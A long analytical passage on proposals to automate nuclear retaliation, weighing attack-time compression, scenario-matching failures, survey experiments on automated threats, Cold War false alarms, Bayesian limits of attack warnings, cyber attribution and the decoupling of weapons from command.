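Lowther and McGiffin call the shrinking of decision time "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to half an hour, or about fifteen minutes if launched from a submarine. Lowther and McGiffin expected new weapons to cut it again, and quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at around five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch.

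O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, reviewed the new Russian weapons and found little change. The Avangard glide vehicle manoeuvres on its way to the target, which makes it hard to predict where the warhead will land. But over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary missile, so leaders would get more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but cannot reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien accepted that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a real danger. But dozens of Soviet submarines could have posed the same danger in the Cold War, and the United States had prepared for it by dispersing its leaders.

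Replying the following month in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) insisted that the new weapons were a substantial threat but did not address the speed of glide vehicles. O'Brien has the stronger argument about the trend. Still, leaders were short of time before any of these weapons existed, and Lowther and McGiffin can base their second premise on that.

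It is less clear that automation would help. The attacks that leave the least time are also the hardest to detect, and a computer monitoring for incoming missiles would get no more warning of a stealthy cruise missile than the president would. Software could save minutes only after sensors had detected something. Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote in 2019 that AI might ease the problem only "to a small degree". A system that responds after detecting nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, can respond to an attack that nobody saw coming. But it is designed to outlast the leaders and does not need to decide faster than they can.

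Cyberattacks can take effect in seconds. This speed matters more for defending networks than for nuclear retaliation, which can wait as long as the weapons survive and someone can order their use.

### How the American dead hand would work

The later War on the Rocks article describes a proposed system in which the president would meet with advisers after an election, in peacetime, to consider a wide range of possible first strikes on the United States and choose a response to each. Staff would enter the choices into the system, which would have two modes.

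In manual mode, AI would process the warning data faster than the present system. Once the president's conference began, the system would display the option closest to the president's earlier choice. The president would still decide, so this is an AI-assisted response. In automatic mode, the system would detect the incoming weapons, match the strike to the closest option and authorise the launch. Lowther and McGiffin imagine a president switching to automatic during a nuclear crisis and telling the adversary.

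Automatic mode has a much looser trigger than Perimeter. The system would act once it detected incoming weapons, without requiring an explosion or lost contact with the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin do not require that the president be dead or out of reach, so the system as they describe it could launch while the president was still checking whether the warning was real.

Lowther and McGiffin compare the design to the Rational Behavior Model, a scheme for controlling autonomous vehicles from the Naval Postgraduate School. *The Rational Behavior Model* (1993) divides a vehicle's software into strategic, tactical and execution levels to connect mission planning with the low-level software that controls the vehicle. As they describe it, AI helps interpret sensor data, while the top-level decisions come from scenarios and outcomes that people planned beforehand. They want the nuclear system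 to work the same way, so that no general-purpose AI ever chooses a target. Several differently designed algorithms would perform each AI function, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

Two arguments support the third premise, that such a system would do what the president wanted. First, presidents are badly prepared for a nuclear decision. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the president does not take part in the exercises that rehearse one. A choice made over several days in peacetime might well reflect the president's wishes better than one made in a bunker. Second, people are unreliable too. Lowther complained that critics expect perfection from AI while accepting human decisions distorted by stress and groupthink. Layers of safeguards have made up for human error so far, and he would put similar layers around the AI system.

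The argument for preparation is sound, but preparation doesn't require automatic mode. Chambers and colleagues proposed a handbook for nuclear crises, adapted to each president's working style, and exercises for the president's main advisers. Both would give a president the benefit of thinking ahead without binding anyone to the result.

### When events match no scenario

An actual attack would differ in some way from every scenario the president had considered. Lowther and McGiffin's system deals with this by choosing the closest scenario, but one scenario will always be closest, even if it is a poor match.

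Suppose a president has chosen a large counterstrike if Russia attacks the missile silos, and a small one if North Korea fires a single missile. Then a cyberattack blinds several satellites, and radar picks up three missiles heading for a Pacific naval base from an unidentified submarine. The number of missiles is closer to the North Korean scenario, but the blinded satellites fit the Russian one better. The programmers must have decided beforehand how much each feature counts. Their weighting, which the president might never have seen even after carefully approving every scenario, would determine which country the United States attacked.

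Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, call the general problem "brittle failure". Rule-based systems fail in conditions for which nobody wrote a rule, and machine-learning systems in situations unlike their training. They judge automated nuclear retaliation highly risky and advise states to avoid it, but see benefits and fairly low risk in using AI to make communications more reliable.

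A designer could make the system accept only close matches, but it would then need a fallback for when there are none. If the fallback is to do nothing, an adversary has a reason to devise an attack unlike anything on the list. If it is to call a person, the system stops working when the leadership is dead, which is when its supporters most want it. The rule about disagreeing algorithms has the same drawback, and it gives no protection when all the algorithms agree on the nearest scenario but that scenario is still far from what has happened.

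The Pentagon does not expect its scenarios to cover everything. The guidance summarised in the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) requires every plan prepared in advance to leave room to tailor the response to the crisis, and planners must be able to write new options as it unfolds. The Furtherance plan left no such room before 1968, because its attack on China was fixed.

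The third premise is also in tension with the fourth. If leaders would certainly have ordered retaliation, a preset response only has to ensure that the order gets through. But a president whose cities are already burning might see no point in killing millions in another country, and an adversary might count on that. To deter such an adversary, the system must do something the president would not have ordered at the time. A supporter of the dead hand can accept this and say that the system carries out the president's peacetime choice, including the choice not to reconsider. That position is consistent, but it makes the dead hand a device for binding the president, which works only if the adversary believes the president is bound.

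### Testing the threat on British politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, ran three survey experiments on whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Similarly, a nuclear-armed country may doubt that any leader would carry out a nuclear threat against it, because doing so invites destruction in return. Automating the response could reduce that doubt, because a computer doesn't factor in that destruction unless someone has programmed it to.

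The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, people keep control of the weapons. In the other, Putin announces that Russian AI will launch them automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is already switched on.

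Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and the risk that Russia would use one by mistake. They also rated their support for crossing the line on a seven-point scale. In the two public studies, each person read one of the two versions. The Members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order, because there were few of them.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to cross the red line | Expected risk of accidental use |
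|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher if automated | Lower if automated; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher if automated |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher if automated | No significant difference | Higher if automated |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower if automated | No significant difference |

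In the first study, participants given the automated version were told that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz later removed that statement, and its counterpart in the human version, because a real system might well include an override. Without these statements, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant. That could be chance, or part of the original effect may have depended on ruling out a human veto.

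The MPs' answers are harder to explain. The theory predicts that automation makes people more cautious by making them believe the threat more. Automation did make the MPs less willing to cross the red line, but it barely changed their belief that Russia would fire. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, puts their average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at 38.5 percent under human control and 39.1 percent under automation. Even among the citizens in the first study, belief accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect.

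Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so may have backed away from the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented machine. The experiment tested neither explanation. The MPs' result gives the fourth premise mixed support, because it suggests that automation can make politicians more cautious, but not because they find retaliation more certain.

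*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a shorter article published that August, called the effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". The higher figure, given as over 13 points, is the effect on the public's belief in the threat and probably comes from the second study. Among MPs, automating the threat had less effect than making it explicit. An explicit threat under human control lowered their support for crossing the red line by 0.39 of a point on the seven-point scale compared with a vague one, and automation lowered it by a further 0.18. Automation did not increase public support for military spending or for keeping British nuclear weapons, although the researchers had expected it to. In the first study, between 42 and 47 percent of citizens still supported crossing the red line.

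### From coercion to cyberattack

The experiment concerns coercion. Russia uses the threat to protect an invasion, and the trigger is an open military response by NATO. Nobody in the scenario attacks Russian sensors or command networks. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might also make it more credible to threaten nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack, but leave this for future research.

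The result may not carry over to cyberattacks. NATO could not send aircraft to Estonia secretly, whereas an intruder may hope that nobody will notice or trace the attack. An automatic threat does little to deter someone who expects to stay hidden. It could even encourage an attack by a third party hoping to start a war between two others.

Most adversaries already believe that the survivors of a decapitating nuclear strike would retaliate if they could, so automation has less doubt to remove about their willingness. It might make adversaries more confident that the survivors would be able to retaliate, but the experiment did not measure this.

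The participants also knew from the text that the automated system was real and running, whereas an actual adversary would have to work that out. Unlike a steering wheel thrown onto the road, a software setting is invisible from outside, and an operator can change it back. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state is very unlikely to show an adversary its source code, since the adversary might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so an adversary may doubt an announcement that they have done so. If automated threats do bring an advantage, a state can try to get it by lying about having such a system, without the risk of building one.

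Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a threat can be effective even if its target is not certain it is real. Recent progress in AI makes the technical claim believable, intelligence agencies may pick up evidence, and a leader who announces such a system stakes some reputation on it. A state that is losing a war, or a ruler who distrusts the army, might seem desperate enough to adopt one. These points are reasonable, but their experiments presented only confirmed threats, so they cannot show how much of the effect would remain if the target had doubts.

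There is little historical evidence for the fourth premise. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that once the United States knew about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If true, this would be the best evidence for the premise, but they gave no source.

Safety features weaken the commitment further. The American proposal includes a switch between manual and automatic modes, which lets a president turn the system off after a false alarm. An adversary who knows about the switch can hope that the president will use it, and could make threats to encourage this. Removing the switch would strengthen the deterrent but leave nobody able to stop a mistake.

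### Survivable forces and delayed orders

The main alternative is to make it safe for leaders to wait. This requires weapons that survive a first strike, communications that still work afterwards, and a policy of not launching on warning alone. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger retaliatory forces as the surest protection against automated threats. They add that a state confident of surviving a first strike has less reason to automate its own threats.

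Lowther and McGiffin considered this option in 2019 and saw serious drawbacks. The country would have to accept the deaths of many Americans in the first strike and the possible loss of its leaders, and might need to move its land-based missiles onto roads and railways. The cost of mobile missiles is a fair objection, but the deaths are a weaker one because firing back does not stop warheads already in flight. A prompt launch could save lives only by destroying weapons the enemy had held in reserve.

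Backup communications address the first premise more directly. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. He also suggested giving submarine captains a letter of last resort, which contains sealed instructions to open if the government has been destroyed. Such a letter is a preset response, but people carry it out, and a captain at sea can take days to establish what has happened.

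AI might also help keep the president connected. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, identified 99 American NC3 systems from public sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged that about 39 percent could plausibly use deep learning, a form of machine learning. Many of these systems handled radio signals or voice and data traffic. None of the designers they interviewed planned to use deep learning there, and the paper also raises the concern that small errors in many systems would add up. Reiner and Wehsener's approach would still leave the decision with the president.

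Refusing to launch on warning alone is the most disputed part of the remedy. Chambers and colleagues wanted more survivable forces and communications but advised against giving up the ability to launch promptly. They made the usual deterrent case for launch under attack and added that an enemy could not predict what a president with minutes to decide would do. Official policy is close to their view. According to the Department of Defense, the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not depend on it for a credible response.

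Winnefeld proposed a compromise called "decide under attack". A president who received an uncertain warning could order retaliation with a delay of a few hours. Bombers would take off at once, while submarines and any surviving silo missiles waited. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president. A president who was certain of an attack could still order an immediate launch.

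A delayed order reduces the risk of two disasters. A president might doubt a real warning and do nothing, or believe a false one and fire missiles that nobody can recall. As with a dead hand, killing the president would no longer prevent retaliation, but a living president still makes the decision in response to a particular warning. Only the last step is preset, with the order taking effect if several hours pass without a cancellation.

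Winnefeld saw one remaining risk, which he thought extremely remote. A false warning and a presidential order would have to coincide with either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the incapacity of the president with no successor available. That reasoning works if the events are independent, but a cyberattack could cause several of them together. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, acknowledge that an attacker might feed a convincing false signal into several warning systems, wait for the president to order a delayed strike, and then cut communications so that an order to cancel it would not arrive.

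They reply that the attacker would have to keep every channel closed for the whole delay. That is much harder than deceiving a president for ten minutes, because with no real missiles falling, the country's other means of communication would be intact and staff could use any of them to reach the forces. The order could also be made safer by requiring that, in addition to the silence, instruments had registered nuclear explosions on American soil before the forces fired. The attacker would then have to fake the explosions as well as the missiles, but retaliation would depend on one more set of sensors.

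## Whether the trigger can be trusted

Sensors and computers have several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Any rule that acts on such reports needs a way to tell when they are wrong. If a state is to retaliate against another for a cyberattack on its warning or command systems, four things must be true:

1. Something in those systems has failed or produced a false report.
2. An attack caused this, and not a fault or a mistake.
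3. A particular, known state carried out the attack.
4. That state was preparing a strike.

Investigators who have weeks can check these four facts one at a time, whereas a preset response has to establish them in minutes, using tests written beforehand. An air force can reasonably order a take-off on the first fact alone, but an attack on another country needs all four.

### Three false warnings and an outage

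In the autumn of 1979 Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, of the White House national security staff, objected to launch under attack, which had just entered the American war plan. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive published in 2019, he wrote that American warning sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that the missile silos were under attack. His other objections would hold even if the warning were perfect. The American missiles would hit some conventional military targets and already empty Soviet silos, which might provoke a major Soviet response. If the president then ordered a larger attack, explosions from the first wave could destroy American warheads arriving in the next. Odom wanted the option cancelled, but the memorandum probably went no further than his superior.

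Opinions of the sensors varied widely in the same collection. A White House briefing paper from early in the Nixon administration warned that half the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, though a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace contractor, called the chance of matching false alarms from two kinds of sensor "infinitesimal".

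A few weeks after Odom's memorandum, on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed a Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert, and that leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles.

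NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The press blamed someone for loading a training tape into the wrong computer, an account that people still repeat but that the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

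A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the next alarm. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes what happened. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles too.

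NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were false because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence did not look like an attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. An intruder could avoid the last two clues by sending every command post the same plausible figures, which would leave the sensors as the only check.

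SAC's reaction was preset, as its duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers and their refuelling tankers on any indication of a missile attack. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews ran to their aircraft again. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape and starting their engines does not commit anyone to war. SAC still raised its standard of evidence afterwards by requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors. Confirming that an alarm was false did not always stop the response. On 3 June, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way.

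The Soviet alarm three years later began when a satellite detected sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds and the program meant to filter out such reflections failed to do so, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. No equipment had broken. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the computer reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false because he thought a real attack would begin with a barrage, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

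Part of the Soviet procedure may already have been automatic. A blog post, Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), reports that with five missiles on the screen, an electronic alert had gone to the general staff without waiting for Petrov. If so, Petrov was telling his superiors to disbelieve an alarm they already had. It is uncertain what they would have done otherwise, because the National Security Archive finds no definitive information on whether Soviet policy was to launch on warning.

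The 2010 outage in Wyoming is closer to what a cyberattack on a command network might look like. On 23 October, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base lost contact with fifty Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force. An officer told a remote command centre, "I… we… have no idea what's happening right now," according to Vice News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*. One control centre had been transmitting out of turn, which jammed the line for the others. The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Guards then needed several hours to inspect all fifty silos, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010).

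Officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) said that backup systems could have fired the missiles during the outage. Blair wrote in Gulf News' *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked* that the crews could not have fired them on the president's orders or told whether an enemy was trying to launch them. Both can be true, because the backup did not depend on those crews. The crews were wrong to fear an attack that morning, but their fear was reasonable. President Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses, and investigators found some that an attacker could have used.

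What an automatic rule would have done in these cases depends on what it was watching:

| Event | Rule: launch if a warning display shows missiles | Rule: launch if satellites and radars both detect missiles | Rule: launch if contact with many missiles is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, simulated attack | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Launch | No launch | No launch |
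| September 1983, sunlight on clouds | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| October 2010, lost contact | No launch | No launch | Launch |

Requiring two kinds of sensor gives the right answer every time, provided the rule takes its data straight from the sensors, because the errors in 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers and equipment behind them. This is slower because radars detect missiles minutes after satellites do. A rule based on Petrov's reasoning about numbers would be faster, but if it ignored any attack of five missiles or fewer, an adversary who knew this could fire five at the capital.

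Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officers might have been jumpier if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Journalists at the time also pointed to the danger that Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own. A Pentagon official would not rule out such a chain reaction. Two states with preset responses could set each other off in this way if a precaution by one triggered the other's response.

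A cyberattack is harder to confirm than a missile launch. A missile gives off heat and reflects radar regardless of what its owner wants others to believe, but the traces of an intrusion are data, which the intruder may be able to alter. No equivalent of radar can settle the question ten minutes later. Even without an intruder, finding the cause of a failure can take a long time. Soon after the June 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and investigators needed more work to settle on the chip. They found the 2010 fault faster, perhaps because the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s, as Pessin (2010) noted in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*.

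### How much an alarm proves

According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 147 conferences in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack, but four alarms brought in more senior officers. Two came from the computer failures, one from an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and one from Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise.

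When attacks are very rare, even an accurate detector will raise more false alarms than true ones. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how many more:

P(attack given alarm) = P(alarm given attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is mounting a cyberattack on the warning system. A monitor raises an alarm on 99 percent of days with an attack and on 1 in 1,000 days without one. Over ten million days, the monitor would catch 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Since 990 of the roughly 11,000 alarms would be real, an alarm would mean about a 9 percent chance of an attack.

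A second monitor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both monitors would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, but they would raise a false alarm on the same day only about ten times. When both raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 99 percent.

If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms came from a cause that affects both, such as a bad software update or a fault in a shared processing centre, there would be about 1,000 joint false alarms, compared with 980 real detections. The chance that a joint alarm meant a real attack would then fall to about 49 percent. McDonnell Douglas's estimate of "infinitesimal" was therefore safe only if nothing connected the two warning systems. In June 1980, a single faulty chip caused false missile warnings to appear on displays in both Nebraska and the Pentagon.

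The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which nobody can measure. An attack would be more likely in a crisis, and if the daily chance rose to 1 in 100, a single alarm would mean a 91 percent chance of an attack. But a crisis may also cause more false alarms. Hart and Goldwater mention that moving or reconfiguring sensors can produce unusual readings, and a military on alert is likely to do both. If false alarms became ten times as common, that chance would drop to 50 percent. A programmer writing the rule in peacetime would have to guess these figures years ahead. The alternative is to let officers adjust them as tension rises, which makes the response less automatic.

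### Who did it, and why

Even if the alarm is real, the military has to establish who carried out the attack. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite et al., 2021), a joint paper by American and Chinese specialists, describes this process, called attribution, as difficult at any time and harder during an attack. It gives two examples of deception. Russian hackers took over an Iranian group's tools and used them against targets in at least thirty-five countries, and some victims may at first have blamed Iran. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics left false clues pointing to North Korea, but investigators eventually traced that attack to Russia as well. Both deceptions were uncovered, so attribution is possible, but a preset response might have struck the wrong country long before the investigators finished. A third party that wanted a war between two nuclear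 states would need the deception to last only until the response began.

An intrusion's purpose is even harder to judge. States have reason to spy on a rival's command network to learn whether the rival is preparing to use nuclear weapons. But as Perkovich and colleagues point out, an intrusion meant only for spying can also give the intruder the means to attack. The intruding state's leaders may not realize how threatening this looks, because the officials who run cyber operations and those who run nuclear command work in separate, secretive groups that seldom talk to each other.

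Perkovich and colleagues discuss one way to test an intruder's purpose. A state that found an intrusion in its core nuclear network would notify the other side and expect it to withdraw. A prompt withdrawal would be some evidence that the intruder was spying rather than preparing an attack, although an attacker might withdraw from one place and stay in another. Chinese participants generally welcomed such commitments, while the Americans mostly thought them inadvisable or impractical.

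Even clear proof of sabotage would not show its purpose. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) describes an argument that James Acton, a nuclear security expert, made in 2018. In a conventional war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would have strong reasons to attack satellites and communications that help the other fight. Many of these also serve nuclear forces, an overlap known as entanglement. As the war went on, one side's nuclear command system might become badly degraded, even though its enemy had only meant to stop its conventional forces. The victim might then conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming. Acton stressed that this could happen to the United States as well as to its opponents. A preset response triggered by a certain level of damage would be especially dangerous in such a war, because conventional fighting alone could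 cause that much damage.

The illustrative example can now include these doubts. Suppose, generously, that there is a 90 percent chance of naming the right state during the crisis, and a 50 percent chance that this state was preparing a strike and not spying or fighting a conventional war. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all four facts hold:

| Evidence | Chance of a cyberattack | Chance that the named state did it to prepare a strike |
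|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 4% |
| Two alarms, with a tenth of false alarms sharing a cause | 49% | 22% |
| Two independent alarms | 99% | 45% |

Even perfect monitors would not raise the last figure above 45 percent, because the remaining doubt is about who attacked and why. Radar tracks of incoming missiles would remove much of that doubt, but then the missiles would be the trigger and the cyberattack only supporting evidence.

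### Network structure and trust in data

Schneider argues that the danger of a cyberattack depends on the shape of the network it hits. Some networks send most of their traffic through a few large hubs. They are efficient and easy to control, but the loss of one hub can cripple them. Others have many small nodes with several routes between them, so they keep working after heavy losses, though they cost more and are harder to control. Schneider combines this difference with entanglement to predict what kind of nuclear use each network makes most likely:

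| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent use | Accidental use |
| Nuclear only | Deliberate use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate use becomes tempting when an attacker is confident that disabling one hub would prevent the enemy from retaliating. Inadvertent use results from a conventional war that damages nuclear systems, as Acton argues. Accidental use happens without anyone choosing to use a nuclear weapon, perhaps because of a misunderstood order or a failed safety device.

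American early warning once relied on a handful of satellites. Schneider describes today's version as a large, varied set of sensors feeding a few big processing centres. Disabling one sensor achieves little, and disabling many is hard because each type requires a different method of attack. The centres are more valuable targets. An attacker might shut one down for a while, but it should have backups, so Schneider worries more about an attacker altering the data inside. The algorithms there are complicated and operators may not fully understand them, so a small manipulation could lead operators to distrust all of the system's output.

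If Schneider is right about the sensors, the loss of any one of them is poor evidence of a coming strike and would make a bad trigger. Her point about the centres also means that, in the Bayes example, two sensors of different types are not independent if both report through the same centre, so their agreement may justify 49 percent confidence rather than 99.

Distrust of the warning data creates a further problem for a preset response. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had coped so well with false data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. Officers who doubt their data can at least look for other evidence. A rule that acts only on trusted data would stop working as soon as an attacker made the data look suspect. If the rule treated corrupted data as a sign of attack, anyone able to corrupt the data could set it off.

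Schneider bases these conclusions on network theory and public descriptions of nuclear forces, and no known attack has tested them. She worries most about manipulated data, which she expects to lead to accidental use. That category fits imperfectly when a president launches because of false data, since the president has chosen to launch, however mistakenly. It fits an automated response to false data much better, because a launch could follow without anyone choosing it.

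### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

Research on how states have responded to cyberattacks is more reassuring than most writing about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which predicts danger. Schneider reviews studies of wargames, public opinion, hacking during conventional wars, and large numbers of cyber incidents. These studies suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and may sometimes calm them. She also reports that people tend to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms, based on Cold War incidents and a 580-player wargame.

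Researchers have offered several explanations. The physical effects of cyberattacks are usually limited and often temporary. Attackers find it hard to keep the access they would need to coerce anyone. Hacking may also arouse less anger than bombing. States whose civilian and military networks depend on each other also have reasons to hold back.

This evidence counts against the assumption that an intrusion into a nuclear network would probably lead to war. But the incidents in these studies mostly concern less frightening targets, because no cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system was publicly known when Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer looked in 2018. A state may react more strongly to a blinded satellite than to spying on its ministries.

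The studies also describe past incidents that stayed contained partly because leaders hesitated, doubted the evidence or thought the damage too small to fight over. A preset retaliation would remove the chance for such restraint, so the more often leaders have shown it, the weaker the case for replacing them.

### Whether AI would improve detection

AI could make the trigger more trustworthy by reducing false alarms without missing attacks. In the illustrative example, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 days to 1 in 100,000 would raise the chance that an alarm signals a real attack from 9 percent to 91 percent. But it would be hard to confirm that the rate is that low. To show it with 95 percent confidence from experience alone, engineers would need about 300,000 days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years. They could test the system much faster on recorded or simulated data,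 but they would have to assume that the data resemble what the system will encounter in use.

This assumption is fairly safe for single missile launches. Countries test missiles often, and by 1980 the United States was already comparing satellite readings with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet launches. A machine-learning system therefore has many real examples to train on. It could also learn to recognize false signals such as sunlight on clouds, although an effect that nobody had recorded might still fool it.

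No large nuclear attack has ever happened, and no cyberattack meant to prepare the way for one is publicly known, so engineers would have to train the system on simulations. The false alarm of November 1979 came from such a simulation, and an AI trained this way might have classified the data on NORAD's screens as a Soviet attack with high confidence. More training would not have helped unless the system also checked the satellites and radars directly.

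Schneider thinks that AI software that combines data from many sensors can identify and discard bad readings, and can keep a usable picture when some sensors are lost. But she also considers the algorithms in the processing centres particularly vulnerable to manipulation. Perkovich and colleagues warn that adding AI could make command systems harder for their operators to understand, and so make a strange result harder to check.

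AI looks most useful for explaining failures, because equipment breaks often and engineers record the failures. In 2010 a program that searched maintenance reports might have shown the crews in Wyoming within minutes that the same type of part had failed at two other bases. An attacker could try to imitate a familiar fault, so the crews would still have had to inspect the silos. But even if they had wrongly accepted the explanation, the backup systems could still have fired the missiles on the president's order.

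## How weapons become separated from the chain of command

A state that distrusts its command network can repair the network or decouple its weapons from it. Decoupling makes weapons usable without the normal chain of command, either by giving an officer authority in advance to use them or by automation. It appeals to leaders who think an intruder could cut them off from their forces.

*A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) distinguishes permission to launch a nuclear weapon from the physical ability to fire it. An authorized launch requires both. Many nuclear weapons have an electronic lock, called a permissive action link, that keeps the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. A crew that has the code can fire without permission, but a crew without it cannot fire even with permission unless it bypasses the lock.

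Suppose a president keeps the codes in the capital and learns during a crisis that an intruder can cut the line to a missile base. The trade then goes like this:

1. If the codes stay in the capital, an intruder who cuts the line leaves the base with working missiles that nobody there can fire. The force "fails safe", although a leader facing an attack might call it useless.
2. The president sends the codes to the base commander, with orders to retaliate if the capital is destroyed. Cutting the line no longer prevents retaliation, so the force now "fails deadly".
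3. The line goes dead, through an attack or a fault. The commander cannot ask whether the capital is still standing and has to judge from the silence and from whatever the base's own instruments show.
4. If the commander judges wrongly, the president cannot correct the mistake or cancel the order, because the message would have to travel over the dead line.

The communication line used to carry questions, corrections and cancellations as well as launch orders. Decoupling weapons from the chain of command makes up only for the loss of launch orders.

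### When states give up control

Narang argues that every nuclear state hands over the physical ability to use its weapons at some point, and that states differ mainly in when they do it. Governments keep these arrangements secret, so his account of when particular countries do this is partly conjecture.

| When control passes to the users | Likely examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | Cold War United States, British submarines, probably France | Confidence in crews and procedures |
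| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea, perhaps India | Doubt that communications would survive an attack |
| Middle of a war, if at all | South Africa in the past, Israel for much of the Cold War | A weapon displayed or tested to bring in outside help |
| Late in a war, perhaps after a nuclear strike | China | Greater fear of unauthorised use than of delay |

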